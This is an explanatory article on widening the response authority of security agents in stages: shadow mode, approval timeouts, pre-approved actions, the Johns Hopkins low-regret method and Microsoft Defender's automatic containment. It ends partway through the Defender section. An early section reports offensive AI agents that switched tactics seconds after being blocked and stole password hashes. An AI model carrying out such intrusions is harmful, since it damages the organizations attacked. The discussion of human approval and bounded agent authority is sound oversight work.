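# Widening the response authority of security agents step by step: shadow mode, pre-approved actions and approval timeouts

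## Why security teams grant response authority in stages

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers, accounts and networks for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts, who judge the alerts, have long had software that detects attacks, but software that also responds to attacks is harder to accept. A security agent is software, now often built around a language model, that investigates alerts and can propose or take actions. Its response authority is the set of actions it may take and the conditions under which it may take them. Organizations seldom grant all of that authority at the start. Many first record what the agent would have done, then let it prepare actions for a person to approve, and only later let it take a few narrow actions without approval.

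### From alert to containment

The work begins with detection. Sensors on laptops, servers, mail systems and firewalls send activity records to a central store, and rules or statistical models raise an alert when something resembles an attack, such as a program encrypting files in bulk or one employee signing in from two continents within an hour. Many alerts have innocent explanations. In triage, an analyst decides whether an alert indicates a real attack, is harmless, or needs more investigation, usually by reading login histories and checking whether other machines have contacted the same address.

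If the attack is real, the next step is containment, which means limiting the attack while it is in progress. Analysts have a few common ways to do this. They can isolate a computer, which cuts every network connection except the one to the security console. They can also disable an account or end its open sessions, block an internet address at the firewall, stop a running program, or quarantine a file. Containment gives the team time for remediation, which removes the intruder for good. Remediation includes rebuilding machines, closing the security hole and changing passwords, and it can take days.

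The longest delay in responding to an attack is often between detecting it and acting on it. On September 21, 2026, attackers broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports the timings the institute published. It took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response, and nine more hours to contain it, so detection took about 1% of the total time. The volunteers had to assemble in person, so a SOC with a night shift should respond much faster, but it still has to find someone who can approve a response.

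### The cost of waiting and the cost of a wrong action

An intruder often gets in through an ordinary laptop or a stolen password and has to move from there to reach the valuable systems. Breakout time is the time between the first access and the move onto a second system. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for financially motivated intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) gives a similar average for 2025, 34 minutes. CrowdStrike's 2018 report gave an average of 1 hour and 58 minutes.

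Both companies sell fast response, and CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't say how many intrusions its average is based on. The measure also covers only intruders who moved to a second machine. Defenders stop some on the first, and others never need a second. In August, for example, CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. Someone had to disable the account to stop that theft, because isolating a laptop would not necessarily have worked.

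CrowdStrike is now moving away from breakout time because its executives consider it too short to be a useful target. AI agents are the main reason. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's operations against attackers, told Columbus that an AI agent issues about 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard issues dozens. In the network of one Argentine healthcare organization, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the defenses blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords) from the server that manages logins, so an analyst who took half an hour to approve a response would have been too late.

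Many intrusions are slower. In October 2026 Rapid7, another security company, reported that human operators still drove most of the attacks it tracked. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median time intruders spent in a network before discovery rose from 11 days to 14 in its 2025 cases, largely because of espionage and North Korean IT workers. When an intruder has already been inside for two weeks, giving an analyst ten more minutes to think adds little risk.

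According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, the median time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A SOC may see the same minor-looking alert at the start of a fast intrusion and a slow one.

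Automation shortens the time it takes to contain a threat, though the published comparisons overstate the gain. ReliaQuest states that organizations can do this within 4 minutes with AI and automation, compared with up to 16 hours manually. The 16-hour figure is the top of a range, so the ratio between the two is not a typical gain.

Acting immediately can also do harm. Isolating a machine cuts a legitimate user off from the network during the working day, and if the machine is a server, everyone who depends on it loses the service. Disabling the wrong account can stop a payroll run or lock out the engineer the team needs to fix the problem. An attacker who learns what triggers the response might even set it off deliberately to cause this kind of disruption.

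A rough inequality shows how the two costs trade off. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is a real attack, *D* the damage the attacker does while a request waits for an answer, and *C* the cost of acting against something harmless. If the analyst would eventually give the right answer, acting without waiting is the better choice when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose the delay would do 20 units of harm. If mistakenly isolating an employee's laptop does 1 unit of harm, acting at once is better when *p* exceeds about 5%. If mistakenly isolating a database server does 100 units, *p* must exceed about 83%. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds explains why teams tend to grant authority by action class, meaning one kind of action on one kind of target. A single grant covering everything the agent can do would be too restrictive for the laptop or too permissive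 for the server.

The inequality also shows why a trial period is useful: the team can learn how far to trust the agent's estimate of *p* before the agent can disconnect anything.

### One alert under different grants of authority

At 2:10 a.m., a laptop in an accounts department starts renaming hundreds of files and deleting its local backups. Both are signs of ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. The security agent checks the laptop's recent history, finds an unfamiliar program that arrived by email the previous afternoon, and decides within a minute to isolate the laptop.

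In *shadow mode*, the agent judges live alerts and the system logs its decisions without carrying them out. Analysts do not rely on these decisions. For example, the agent may decide at 2:11 to isolate a laptop, but the laptop stays online until an analyst reaches the alert, perhaps at 2:40. Later the team compares the agent's decisions with the analysts'. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which they made the same decision. Precision is the share of cases in which the agent acted, or in shadow mode would have acted, that were real attacks. A missed attack is a real one that the agent judged harmless. Because shadow mode disconnects nobody, it provides no direct evidence of how much disruption a mistaken isolation would cause or whether the isolation command would have worked.

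Granting authority in stages is an older idea than AI agents. Intrusion prevention systems, which inspect network traffic and drop what looks hostile, have long had monitor-only settings. So have web application firewalls, which do the same for requests to a website. In ModSecurity, an open-source web firewall, the DetectionOnly setting runs the rules and writes to the log but lets requests through. Administrators can use it to find and fix rules that would have blocked real customers before they switch blocking on.

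In *recommend-only mode* the agent proposes an action and the analyst decides whether to carry it out. The analyst who opens the alert at 2:40 finds the evidence already gathered and a suggestion to isolate, then does it from the console. This saves investigation time but doesn't shorten the half hour before anyone looked. An analyst who sees the agent's answer first may also go along with it, so agreement in this mode is weaker evidence that the agent is right than agreement in shadow mode.

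In *approval mode*, the agent prepares the action but executes it only after a person confirms. The on-call analyst gets a phone alert at 2:11 and can take the laptop off the network within seconds by tapping once. If the analyst is asleep or busy with another incident, the encryption continues.

An *approval timeout* is the point at which a rule determines whether the agent acts on an unanswered request or keeps waiting. If the team sets it at 15 minutes, then at 2:26 the agent either isolates the laptop or leaves the request open. Acting by default makes approval closer to a 15-minute veto. If the agent waits instead, the laptop stays connected for as long as nobody is at the desk, possibly until the day shift arrives. Darktrace's human confirmation mode and Sophos's managed service both have to handle unanswered requests.

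The last arrangement is a *pre-approved action set*, a list of actions the agent may take without asking, each with stated conditions and exclusions. Here the set might let the agent isolate employee laptops that show both mass file changes and backup deletion, except for laptops that control laboratory or medical equipment. The accounts laptop meets the conditions, so the agent isolates it at 2:11 and notifies the analyst, who can reconnect it if the alarm was false. If the laptop had been excluded, the agent would have had to ask first.

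A SOC can use all of these modes at once, with laptop isolation pre-approved, account disabling in approval mode and any action on a server still in shadow mode. Promotion gives an agent more authority over one class of action based on its record, and demotion reduces that authority.

### How much authority teams allow

Surveys suggest that most organizations do not yet pre-approve actions for AI. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 86% of respondents did not allow AI to take even small remediation actions without human oversight, and 74% were limiting its autonomy in the SOC until its decisions became easier to explain. Yet 67% had agentic AI somewhere in their security tools, so many organizations evidently have agents that they do not let act without oversight.

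Darktrace, which sells software that responds to attacks autonomously, ran the survey online with the research firm AimPoint Group in October and November 2025. It drew 1,540 respondents from 14 countries. Most held leadership roles, and only 8% were operators, analysts or incident responders, so the answers are better evidence of policy than of how teams work in practice. Some respondents may also have taken "human oversight" to mean approval before every action, and others to mean a person who watches and can reverse an action.

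Oddly, 74% were waiting for better explanations, even though 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind the AI's output. Perhaps a manager who understands one decision still cannot predict how the agent will behave on the next thousand. If so, a track record would do more than better explanations to persuade managers to grant agents authority. Darktrace draws a conclusion closer to its business, that autonomy should expand as trust grows because waiting for confirmation delays the response and leaves gaps when the team is overwhelmed or away. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the survey did not measure how much damage those delays caused.

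Arctic Wolf, which sells managed security services, published a second survey in 2026, for which Sapio Research questioned 1,350 security and IT decision-makers. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates*, only 14% called AI central to their security operations strategy. While 72% said AI was more capable than humans at identifying threats, 53% trusted it to perform narrowly defined actions such as blocking a malicious internet address at a firewall, and the reluctance came from worry about false positives. Many respondents therefore consider AI better than people at recognizing an attack but do not trust it to block an address.

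Arctic Wolf's 53% and Darktrace's 86% are consistent. The first figure concerns trust in a narrow action that is easy to undo, and the second concerns what organizations permit without oversight. A manager can trust an agent to block an address and still want someone to review the block first.

Research prototypes follow the same pattern, and defensive ones can be compared with offensive ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorts 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems from the academic literature by how much each may do without human approval.

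| Level of autonomy | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0: recommends only | 0 | 5 |
| 1: assists a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2: carries out parts of the work, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3: plans and executes from end to end with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

83% of the offensive systems run on their own, compared with 14% of the defensive ones. The offensive systems often work in sandboxes, closed test environments where a mistake harms nobody, while a defensive agent in a working SOC acts on machines that people are using. Even the five defensive systems at level 3 may not be used to contain attacks. The example Shahriar and colleagues name deals with threat intelligence, which involves reading and sorting reports about attackers.

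Few papers in this literature study containment. Among the defensive stages, the same authors found 27 papers on detection and 19 on remediation but only 6 on response. They attribute the rarity of fully autonomous response to the operational consequences of quarantining machines or cutting connections, and they regard the low autonomy of defensive agents as a deliberate choice rather than a gap in capability. That is plausible, but it can't be established from the paper counts, because a designer who doubted the agent's judgment would also have added an approval step.

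Security agents need limits as their authority widens, but research on those limits has been slower than research on making agents able to act. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026 and concludes that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behavior. It lists 13 of the 100 papers under designs with an explicit layer that constrains, audits or filters what the agent does.

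## The Johns Hopkins "low-regret" method for choosing actions to pre-approve

The low-regret method predates language-model agents. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a nonprofit research division of the university, developed it between 2018 and 2021 as a test for deciding which responses software can carry out in a SOC without asking anyone first. The software was a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which follows a written workflow to collect data from a team's other security tools and send them commands. A SOAR platform does not reason about an alert as an agent does, but the team still has to choose what it may do without approval.

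Johns Hopkins APL's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) points out that many organizations required staff to approve every response their own tools proposed, yet let antivirus vendors delete files from the same machines without seeing how the vendors made that decision. These organizations evidently accepted automatic action under some conditions, so the laboratory advised them to ask when an action is safe to automate rather than whether to automate it.

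Frick (2021), in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators*, calls an action low-regret if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations, whether or not the threat assessment behind it is correct. An action that may disrupt operations is high-regret. Charles Frick, who ran the laboratory's pilot with state governments, repeated his colleague Kimberly Watson's shorter version of the idea, "it's OK to be wrong as long as you're not sorry," in Route Fifty's *States testing automated, shared threat intelligence cut response time to minutes* (2020).

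In the inequality *p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, a trial in shadow mode improves the estimate of *p*, the chance of a real attack. The low-regret test instead selects actions for which *C*, the harm done by a mistake, is close to zero. If waiting would do 20 units of harm (*D*) and a mistake would do 0.01 (*C*), acting at once is better whenever *p* exceeds about 0.05%, or one real attack in 2,000 alerts, so a rough estimate of *p* is enough. Acting on a rough estimate also saves time. *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage* (Frick, 2021) points out that proving an address is malicious often takes longer than the attacker goes on using it.

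### The benefit and regret matrix

The laboratory sorted responses by benefit and regret. The examples in the table are the laboratory's, but it gave none for responses with low benefit and high regret.

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| **High benefit** | Blocking or removing malware; locking an account after repeated failed logins. Automation is already common. | Dealing with a compromised website that the organization depends on; installing security patches. People oversee the response, and the organization's appetite for risk determines how much it automates. |
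| **Low benefit** | Blocking a suspect address that nobody in the organization has ever tried to reach; blocking unauthorized sites; removing adware. This is the best place to add automation. | Responding to an unconfirmed threat in a way that could do serious damage. The team should investigate first and not automate. |

"Benefit" here depends partly on how sure the team is of the threat. Low-benefit responses address unconfirmed threats, but the laboratory still wanted teams to automate them wherever regret was low. Vendors rarely do this by default because the decision depends on local conditions. For example, a county government can check whether anyone there visits a given address, which an antivirus company cannot know.

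For high-benefit, high-regret cases, the laboratory recommended prevention over a faster response. A team that cannot safely take down an essential website quickly should use protections that work until the weakness is fixed. The laboratory believed that low benefit combined with high regret kept most organizations from automating anything, because they did not know enough about their own networks to predict what a response would break.

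Locking an account after repeated failed logins, one of the examples, fits poorly with Frick's later definition because it disrupts the work of a user who has merely forgotten a password. An attacker with a list of usernames can also use it to lock out a whole department. The laboratory counted lockout as low-regret because experts and regulators accept it as a response to a well-understood risk. Besides actions that break nothing, the 2018 matrix therefore included some whose occasional damage is widely accepted, which the 2021 definition excludes.

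### Blocking an address, step by step

The laboratory developed the method most fully for indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as an internet address, a domain name, the fingerprint of a malicious file or the sender of a phishing email. Organizations share indicators in feeds so that others can block them. Watson (2021), in *Deploying Indicators of Compromise (IOCs) for Network Defense*, found that many SOCs subscribe to feeds but seldom use them because they contain too many indicators and too much noise.

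The sharing organization can do some of the sorting before it sends anything. Johns Hopkins APL's published scoring rules count any suspicious domain less than 30 days old as low-regret, since few organizations depend on a website that new. For an IP address, the software first checks a list of known good addresses. If the source of the report is highly reliable, its alert can determine the score. Otherwise, to count as low-regret, the address must appear on a block list and have no more than two domains pointing to it, because blocking an address that hosts hundreds of websites would also block harmless ones. The laboratory left out reputation services, which rate how suspicious an address is, and used only checks that software could run with existing or free data.

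The software rescores a low-regret indicator when a new source reports it, or when it turns up again more than seven days after the last scoring. Analysts can raise the score after examining the evidence, and a separate revocation workflow corrects indicators that the software wrongly marked as low-regret.

The receiving organization then applies its own checks, in an order that Frick set out:

1. Discard indicators that local rules identify as false positives.
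2. Discard those that existing security tools already block.
3. Compare the rest with an allow list of addresses, websites and files that the organization uses. Send any match to an analyst.
4. Search the network's records for any contact with the indicator, by any user or tool. If there has never been any, block it.
5. For the indicators that remain, consult logs, reputation services and local policy. Block those that pass and send the others to an analyst.
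6. Build each block so that someone can easily undo it, and review the blocks regularly.

The search for past contact comes before the reputation lookups because lookups use up bandwidth and paid licenses. If the local search is enough to settle most indicators, the team pays for far fewer lookups.

Suppose a county government receives two indicators one morning. One is a six-day-old domain with a fake login page for a parcel company. The county's tools do not block it yet, it is not on the allow list, and nobody in the county has ever visited it, so the workflow blocks it within minutes. Nobody has proved that the domain is malicious, but if the block is a mistake, the county loses access only to a site that nobody there has used.

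The other indicator is a shared cloud address that another organization reported for spreading malware. The county's payroll provider uses the same address. Because the address is on the allow list, the workflow sends it to an analyst and payroll keeps running. If the county had forgotten to list it, the search in step 4 would have found last week's connections and held off the automatic block, leaving the slower checks in step 5 to catch the problem.

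The method is weakest with things that an organization needs but rarely uses, such as a tax portal that the finance office opens once a year. "Never contacted" only means "not in the logs that were searched", and the example workflow for an earlier trial in *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results* (Frick, 2018) searched only the previous 30 days. A yearly portal would look unused for most of the year, and only the allow list would protect it. A website that a state sets up for an emergency has a similar problem at first, because it is both new and unvisited. A team that blocks automatically will sometimes make these mistakes, so the undo step matters.

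### The pilot with state and local governments

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) paid for a one-year trial of the method on working government systems. Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas and Maricopa County in Arizona took part, along with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which is run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security and circulates threat information among state and local governments. Software extracted indicators from sources including MS-ISAC's network sensors, then scored and distributed them, and SOAR tools at the participating governments acted on them. Johns Hopkins APL's *Shareable Automation and Orchestration Workflows* (2020) provides more than one workflow for many of the tasks, so that governments willing to accept different levels of risk could choose how much to automate.

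CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response* reports that the time from first identifying an indicator to blocking it fell from an average of three days to about three minutes. StateScoop's *Automated cyberthreat intelligence pilot reduced states' response times to minutes* says the manual process could often take as long as three days, so the typical saving may be smaller than CISA's figures suggest. It also reports that governments that automated the work but kept a person to approve each action took about eight hours. Most of the difference between eight hours and three minutes must be time spent waiting for that person.

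One state blocked nearly 500,000 attacks using the feed, 56% of them on the day the indicator was first detected. Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* puts the first-day count at 270,000. Neither account defines an attack. If the state counted every refused connection, a single machine scanning its network could have produced thousands, and the total would be a poor measure of how many break-ins the feed prevented. The figures also come from only one participant in a program that grew to 16 states, cities and large counties. The laboratory's announcement gives no count of mistaken blocks, although the purpose of the test was to avoid disruption.

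Frick reported that up to 99% of incoming indicators that were not false positives met the threshold for automatic blocking, because nobody in the organization had ever used the address, site or file. This is a best case, and it excludes everything the filter had already removed. The laboratory gives a much lower figure, about one third, with its scoring rules, but that figure comes from a different test on different data. It is the share of all incoming threat intelligence that software could score as low-regret within seconds at the sharing organization.

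Frick also found from the pilots that organizations used analysts' time more efficiently when analysts reviewed automatic blocks afterwards and fixed any problems than when they examined each indicator before blocking it. Frick's paper contains no hours or error rates for this, but a hypothetical example shows why it is plausible. If an analyst needed two minutes per indicator, approving 1,000 would take 33 hours. If 990 of those indicators concerned addresses that nobody uses, the analyst would spend nearly all of that time on decisions where a mistake would do almost no harm.

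The laboratory's publicity for the state pilot also cites a drop from 11 hours to 10 minutes, but that figure comes from older work. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL, FS-ISAC Operationalize the Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense Framework* reported it in 2017, along with a time of one second for some pre-approved responses. A pilot with three financial institutions followed in 2018.

| Trial | Interval timed | By hand | With automation |
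|---|---|---|---|
| Early APL work, reported in 2017 | Investigating and responding to an event | 11 hours | 10 minutes |
| Financial institutions, 2018 | From producing an indicator to closing the ticket | 9 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes, with a person approving |
| State and local governments, 2020 | From first identifying an indicator to blocking it | About three days | About 8 hours with approval, 3 minutes without |

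In the financial pilot, the software produced an indicator in one minute and began the response about three minutes later. The remaining three hours went to human approval and closing the ticket. In the manual process, that last stage had taken ten minutes once an analyst got to it. Automation had moved the delay into the approval queue, and Frick advised organizations to build workflows from which they could easily remove the human steps "as comfort increases". Frick did not say how many correct decisions a team should see before removing them. For low-regret actions, the organization searches its own records instead of running a long trial of the software's judgment.

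### What a harmless block is worth

If nobody in an organization has ever contacted an address, blocking it may accomplish nothing. The block helps only if either someone would have contacted the address later or an attacker would have used it against the organization, and no other tool would have stopped the connection. In the inequality, *C* and *D* are therefore often both tiny.

Watson responded to this objection by saying that blocking an indicator is worth the effort only if the attacker is reusing it against several organizations and they share it before the security industry labels it malicious. Once it is labeled, commercial tools block it anyway, and the attacker has often abandoned it. The addresses from which attackers control infected machines are the easiest indicators for them to change, but are also among those that organizations share most. Addresses used for phishing or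 the initial break-in are more useful, partly because reputation services may never list them. Watson suggested letting a SOC's own blocks expire once industry tools block the same indicators.

The state pilot's results fit this account, since more than half of the blocked attempts in the one reporting state came on the first day. The blocks also stopped actual traffic involving some of the listed indicators. A block that takes little effort doesn't need to succeed often to be worthwhile, as long as software applies it.

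The method can delay urgent alerts, because past contact with an address makes blocking it riskier for the organization but also makes the alert more urgent. Suppose a laptop is already sending files to an attacker's server. The search finds that contact, so the indicator fails the low-regret test and may end up in an analyst's queue, while the software immediately blocks hundreds of addresses that nobody has visited. The laboratory answered that automating the easy cases gives analysts time for systems that may already be compromised. That helps an overloaded day shift, but not a SOC with no analysts on duty overnight.

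### The feed since the pilot

CISA announced that the low-regret feed was operational and open to MS-ISAC members nationwide, and it published 85 workflows for anyone to adapt. Since then the method has largely disappeared from public descriptions of the feed. MS-ISAC began redesigning its threat intelligence in late 2020 and described the resulting feeds as sharing indicators that it had first confirmed as malicious, active and relevant. This differs from the low-regret test because it requires establishing that the threat is real. Frick wanted to avoid having to do that before a block because the answer tends to come too late.

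In 2026, the Center for Internet Security's *Real-Time Indicator Feeds* still lists automatic blocking as one use of the data but does not mention regret. According to the Center's *Standard Feed Formats*, members choose among collections divided by source and by how widely members may share the contents. Some of the old scoring may remain in the system, but members can no longer tell from these descriptions which indicators are safe to block even if the assessment is wrong. CISA has moved its *Applying Low Regret Methodology for Response to Indicators White Paper* to an archive of material that may not reflect current policy.

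Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* reports that subscribers to the feeds grew from a few hundred to more than 7,500 after the redesign. In 2024 the Center's analysts removed or restricted stale sources. Some of these were federal sources that supplied over 35% of the incoming data, but on average less than 2% of their data was unique and shareable. The Center says the cleanup significantly reduced false positives. MS-ISAC began charging for membership in June 2025, after losing federal funding. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would restore that funding, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). In September, StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) reported that the Center had started a cyber defense pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments.

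### Computers and accounts in use

Isolating a computer or disabling an account almost always affects something that a person relies on. There are exceptions, such as an account that nobody has used for a year, which a team can disable for much the same reason that it blocks an unvisited address. But a team can't establish from the logs that nobody will miss an accountant's laptop, so *C* is no longer close to zero and the accuracy of the alert matters again.

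*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulation based on a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases. When a human reviewed every alert, the simulated SOC contained 32 of the attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When the software isolated anything the model called malicious with at least 80% confidence, the median time fell to 8.9 minutes and human reviews fell from 76 a day to 6. However, the SOC contained only 17 attacks, and 2 of the software's 16 actions a day isolated something harmless, such as an engineer working on an incident. Raising the threshold to 95% barely helped, with 1.3 wrongful actions in 14.

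The missing attacks, unlike the wrongful isolations, came from alerts that the model closed in the simulation because it judged them benign. Nobody looked at those alerts again. Wrongly closing an alert leaves an attacker in place, though closing alerts can look low-regret because it disconnects no one. A team could let an agent isolate laptops but require a person to review the alerts it wants to close.

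Several parts of the Johns Hopkins method carry over to machines and accounts. The allow list becomes a list of exclusions, such as servers and medical equipment. The undo step becomes a quick way to reconnect a machine. Reviewing actions afterwards is still possible, but a wrongly isolated employee cannot work until that review happens. However, that employee will probably call the help desk, while a wrong block on an unused address can go unnoticed for months.

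*Low-Regret Response Actions* (Watson and Hancock, 2018) also advises teams to measure regret directly by carrying out a response at regular intervals, even when there is no attack, to learn when the action is harmless. For example, a team might end every employee's login session on Sunday nights. If nobody complains for two months, the team has good evidence that the action is low-regret on Sunday nights, though not that it is harmless on a Tuesday morning. Shadow mode cannot supply such evidence. However, rehearsals can disrupt work, and few teams would want to rehearse isolating the payroll server.

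All this requires a team that knows its network well. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may flag normal behavior as an attack, isolate the system and disrupt services. The directorate considers such platforms usually unsuitable for organizations without an experienced security team.

A later proposal loosens the test to cover machines in use. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that an accountable person define an "action envelope" in advance, similar to the action sets that developers now write for language-model agents. An action belongs in the envelope if the organization can reverse it within a tolerable time. Quarantining a computer that is sending out stolen data is one candidate. Actions outside the envelope need approval, and if they cannot wait for it, the security agent may not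 take them. Under this rule a team accepts some disruption but limits how long it lasts, so the tolerable time has to depend on the target. An accountant can probably manage without a laptop for 20 minutes at night, but a server that routes emergency calls will miss calls if it is disconnected for that long, and reconnecting it will not recover them.

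## Microsoft Defender's move from approval by default to automatic containment

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint watches laptops and servers for signs of attack and can respond to them. At first, by default, a person had to approve every remediation its automated investigations proposed. In August 2020 Microsoft made automatic remediation the default for new customers, and by 2026 a newer feature was cutting laptops off from the network without approval. The Johns Hopkins method looked for actions so harmless that a rough estimate of *p*, the chance of a real attack, was enough. Microsoft wanted to act on machines and accounts that people were using, so it needed a high *p* and a way to reverse mistakes.

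### Approval for every remediation

An automated investigation usually started when an alert fired. According to Microsoft, software examined the evidence on the computer and gave each item one of three verdicts: malicious, suspicious or no threats found. It then prepared remediation actions, such as quarantining a file, stopping a service or removing a scheduled task. If the same malicious file was on another computer, the investigation expanded to include that computer.

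If an employee opened an infected attachment, the investigation might find the attachment, the program it installed and a scheduled task that restarted the program every morning. Under the original default, all three removals stayed pending in a list called the Action center until someone in the organization approved or rejected them.

This was approval mode, with a timeout that defaulted to inaction. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, pending actions expire after seven days, which has the same effect as rejecting them. A SOC that checks the list every morning responds some hours late, but in a small company where nobody opens the list, malware that Defender has already identified can stay on the machine.

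Microsoft changed the default for new customers on August 16, 2020. The following January, a Microsoft employee posting as israelcohen (2021) announced in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that from February 16 Microsoft would also move existing customers to full automation if they had opted into public previews, which let them try features before general release. Customers could switch back, and Microsoft did not change automation levels they had already set for device groups.

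The rollout order was fairly cautious, because new customers had no habits built around the approval list and preview customers had volunteered for early changes. But Defender's authority widened without any customer having to decide, so a security team that missed the announcement allowed Defender to remove files by not objecting.

Some older customers may never have moved to automatic containment. Microsoft's documentation still lists required approval for all folders as the default for organizations that joined before August 16, 2020 and never defined device groups. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) points out that in these organizations, Defender may have spent years proposing removals that nobody approved. Everywan sells managed security and has no count of the organizations affected, but the default settings make this possible.

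### What each level lets through

Between approval for everything and full automation, Microsoft offered levels that depend on where a file is stored.

| Automation level | What Defender does without approval | What waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Remediates anything it judges malicious | No individual remediation |
| Semi, core folders | Remediates files outside the operating system's folders | Files in core folders, such as the Windows directory |
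| Semi, non-temp folders | Remediates files in temporary folders | Files everywhere else |
| Semi, all folders | Investigates only | Remediation of any file |
| No automated response | Nothing, because no automated investigation runs | Nothing, because no investigation proposes an action |

The two middle levels use a file's location as a rough guide to *C*, the harm a mistake would do. A user can download an installer again if Defender wrongly quarantines it in a temporary folder, but the computer may not start if Defender removes the wrong file from the Windows directory. But an attacker normally needs administrator rights to put a file in that directory, so approval may take longest for malware from the intruders with the most control.

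A team could use the levels as steps, starting with automatic removal in temporary folders and widening Defender's authority as its record of correct removals grew. Microsoft does not suggest how long that record should be. It recommends full automation for all customers.

One approval rule depended on the number of devices rather than the type of file. When an investigation found the same item on ten or more devices, someone had to approve expanding the investigation to them. Without that rule, a wrong verdict on a company's own payroll program could have spread to every device in the finance department within minutes.

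### The evidence for full automation

israelcohen gave three reasons for the change of default: malware detection had become more accurate, customers could now undo remediation actions, and Microsoft had improved the infrastructure behind the investigations. The post also compared customers over the previous year. Organizations on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than organizations on lower levels.

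A difference of that size could arise even if detection were the same. Suppose both groups met the same amount of malware, and full automation removed 140 samples while the lower levels removed 100. Then the lower levels left in place 40 of the 140 samples that Defender could have removed, or about 29%. Many of those removals probably lapsed because nobody answered the approval request. Analysts may have rejected others because the file was a legitimate program, in which case some of the extra removals under full automation were mistakes. The comparison doesn't show how many requests were neglected and how many were correctly refused, which is what a team would most want to know before giving up approval.

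Customers also chose their automation level or kept the default, instead of being assigned one at random. An organization that turns on full automation may have more computers, more careless users or fewer analysts than one that doesn't. The post does not state how many customers were compared, whether the comparison adjusted for their size, or whether the lower levels included "no automated response", under which investigations remove nothing. If that level was included, part of the 40% came from comparing full automation with none.

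The number of samples removed also doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, because a malicious attachment that nobody would have opened counts as much as a program about to encrypt a file server. israelcohen wrote that fully automated organizations contained threats in thousands of cases, while others remained at high risk because approvals took so long. The post includes no count of infections that spread while approvals were pending.

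The largest gap is the rate of wrong removals. israelcohen reported that accuracy had increased but gave no figure from before or after. Microsoft could have supplied one by reporting how many automatic removals customers later reversed with the undo function. That count would have left out mistakes that nobody noticed, but it would have given customers some idea of how often they would need to undo a removal.

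Undo makes mistakes less harmful. An analyst who learns that a quarantined file was harmless can restore it on one device or across the whole organization, although any work that failed in the meantime is still lost. The 40% figure is fairly good evidence that approval queues leave malware in place, but it is old. Everywan found it in Microsoft's documentation in August 2026, still described as data from "the past year".

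### From removing files to containing attacks

Removing files does little against an intruder who has a stolen password and uses ordinary Windows tools. In 2023 Microsoft introduced automatic attack disruption for such cases. It is part of Defender XDR (extended detection and response), which combines data from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications. Microsoft describes three stages:

1. Defender correlates signals from several products into a single incident.
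2. It identifies the computers and accounts that the attacker controls and is using to spread.
3. It contains them.

*Microsoft Defender XDR automatic attack disruption* (Partyka, 2024) shows with an example why correlation raises *p*. An employee clicks a link in an email, the employee's laptop connects to an internet address, and shortly afterwards someone signs in to the employee's account from that same address. Either event alone could be innocent, because people click links all day and an unfamiliar sign-in may come from a hotel. But there is no good reason for a sign-in to come from a website the employee has just visited. The likely explanation is adversary-in-the-middle phishing, in which a fake login page passes the password on to the real service and steals the resulting session.

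Defender can then disable the account. It can also "contain" a user, which means protected computers block that user's remote connections and file changes while the account stays active elsewhere. When Defender contains a device, other protected computers block communication with it, so this works even if the device has no Defender software.

Partyka, a researcher at Microsoft, used an attack on an American logistics company in October 2022 to show what such actions might have prevented. The phishing email arrived at 1:05 p.m., and the SOC reset the victim's password at 6:30 p.m. By then the attacker had read the mailbox, hidden incoming replies and asked the accounts team to pay an invoice. Partyka marked two earlier points at which Defender could have disabled the account. This after-the-fact reconstruction shows that the attack left enough evidence to act on, but not how many innocent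 sign-ins would have looked the same.

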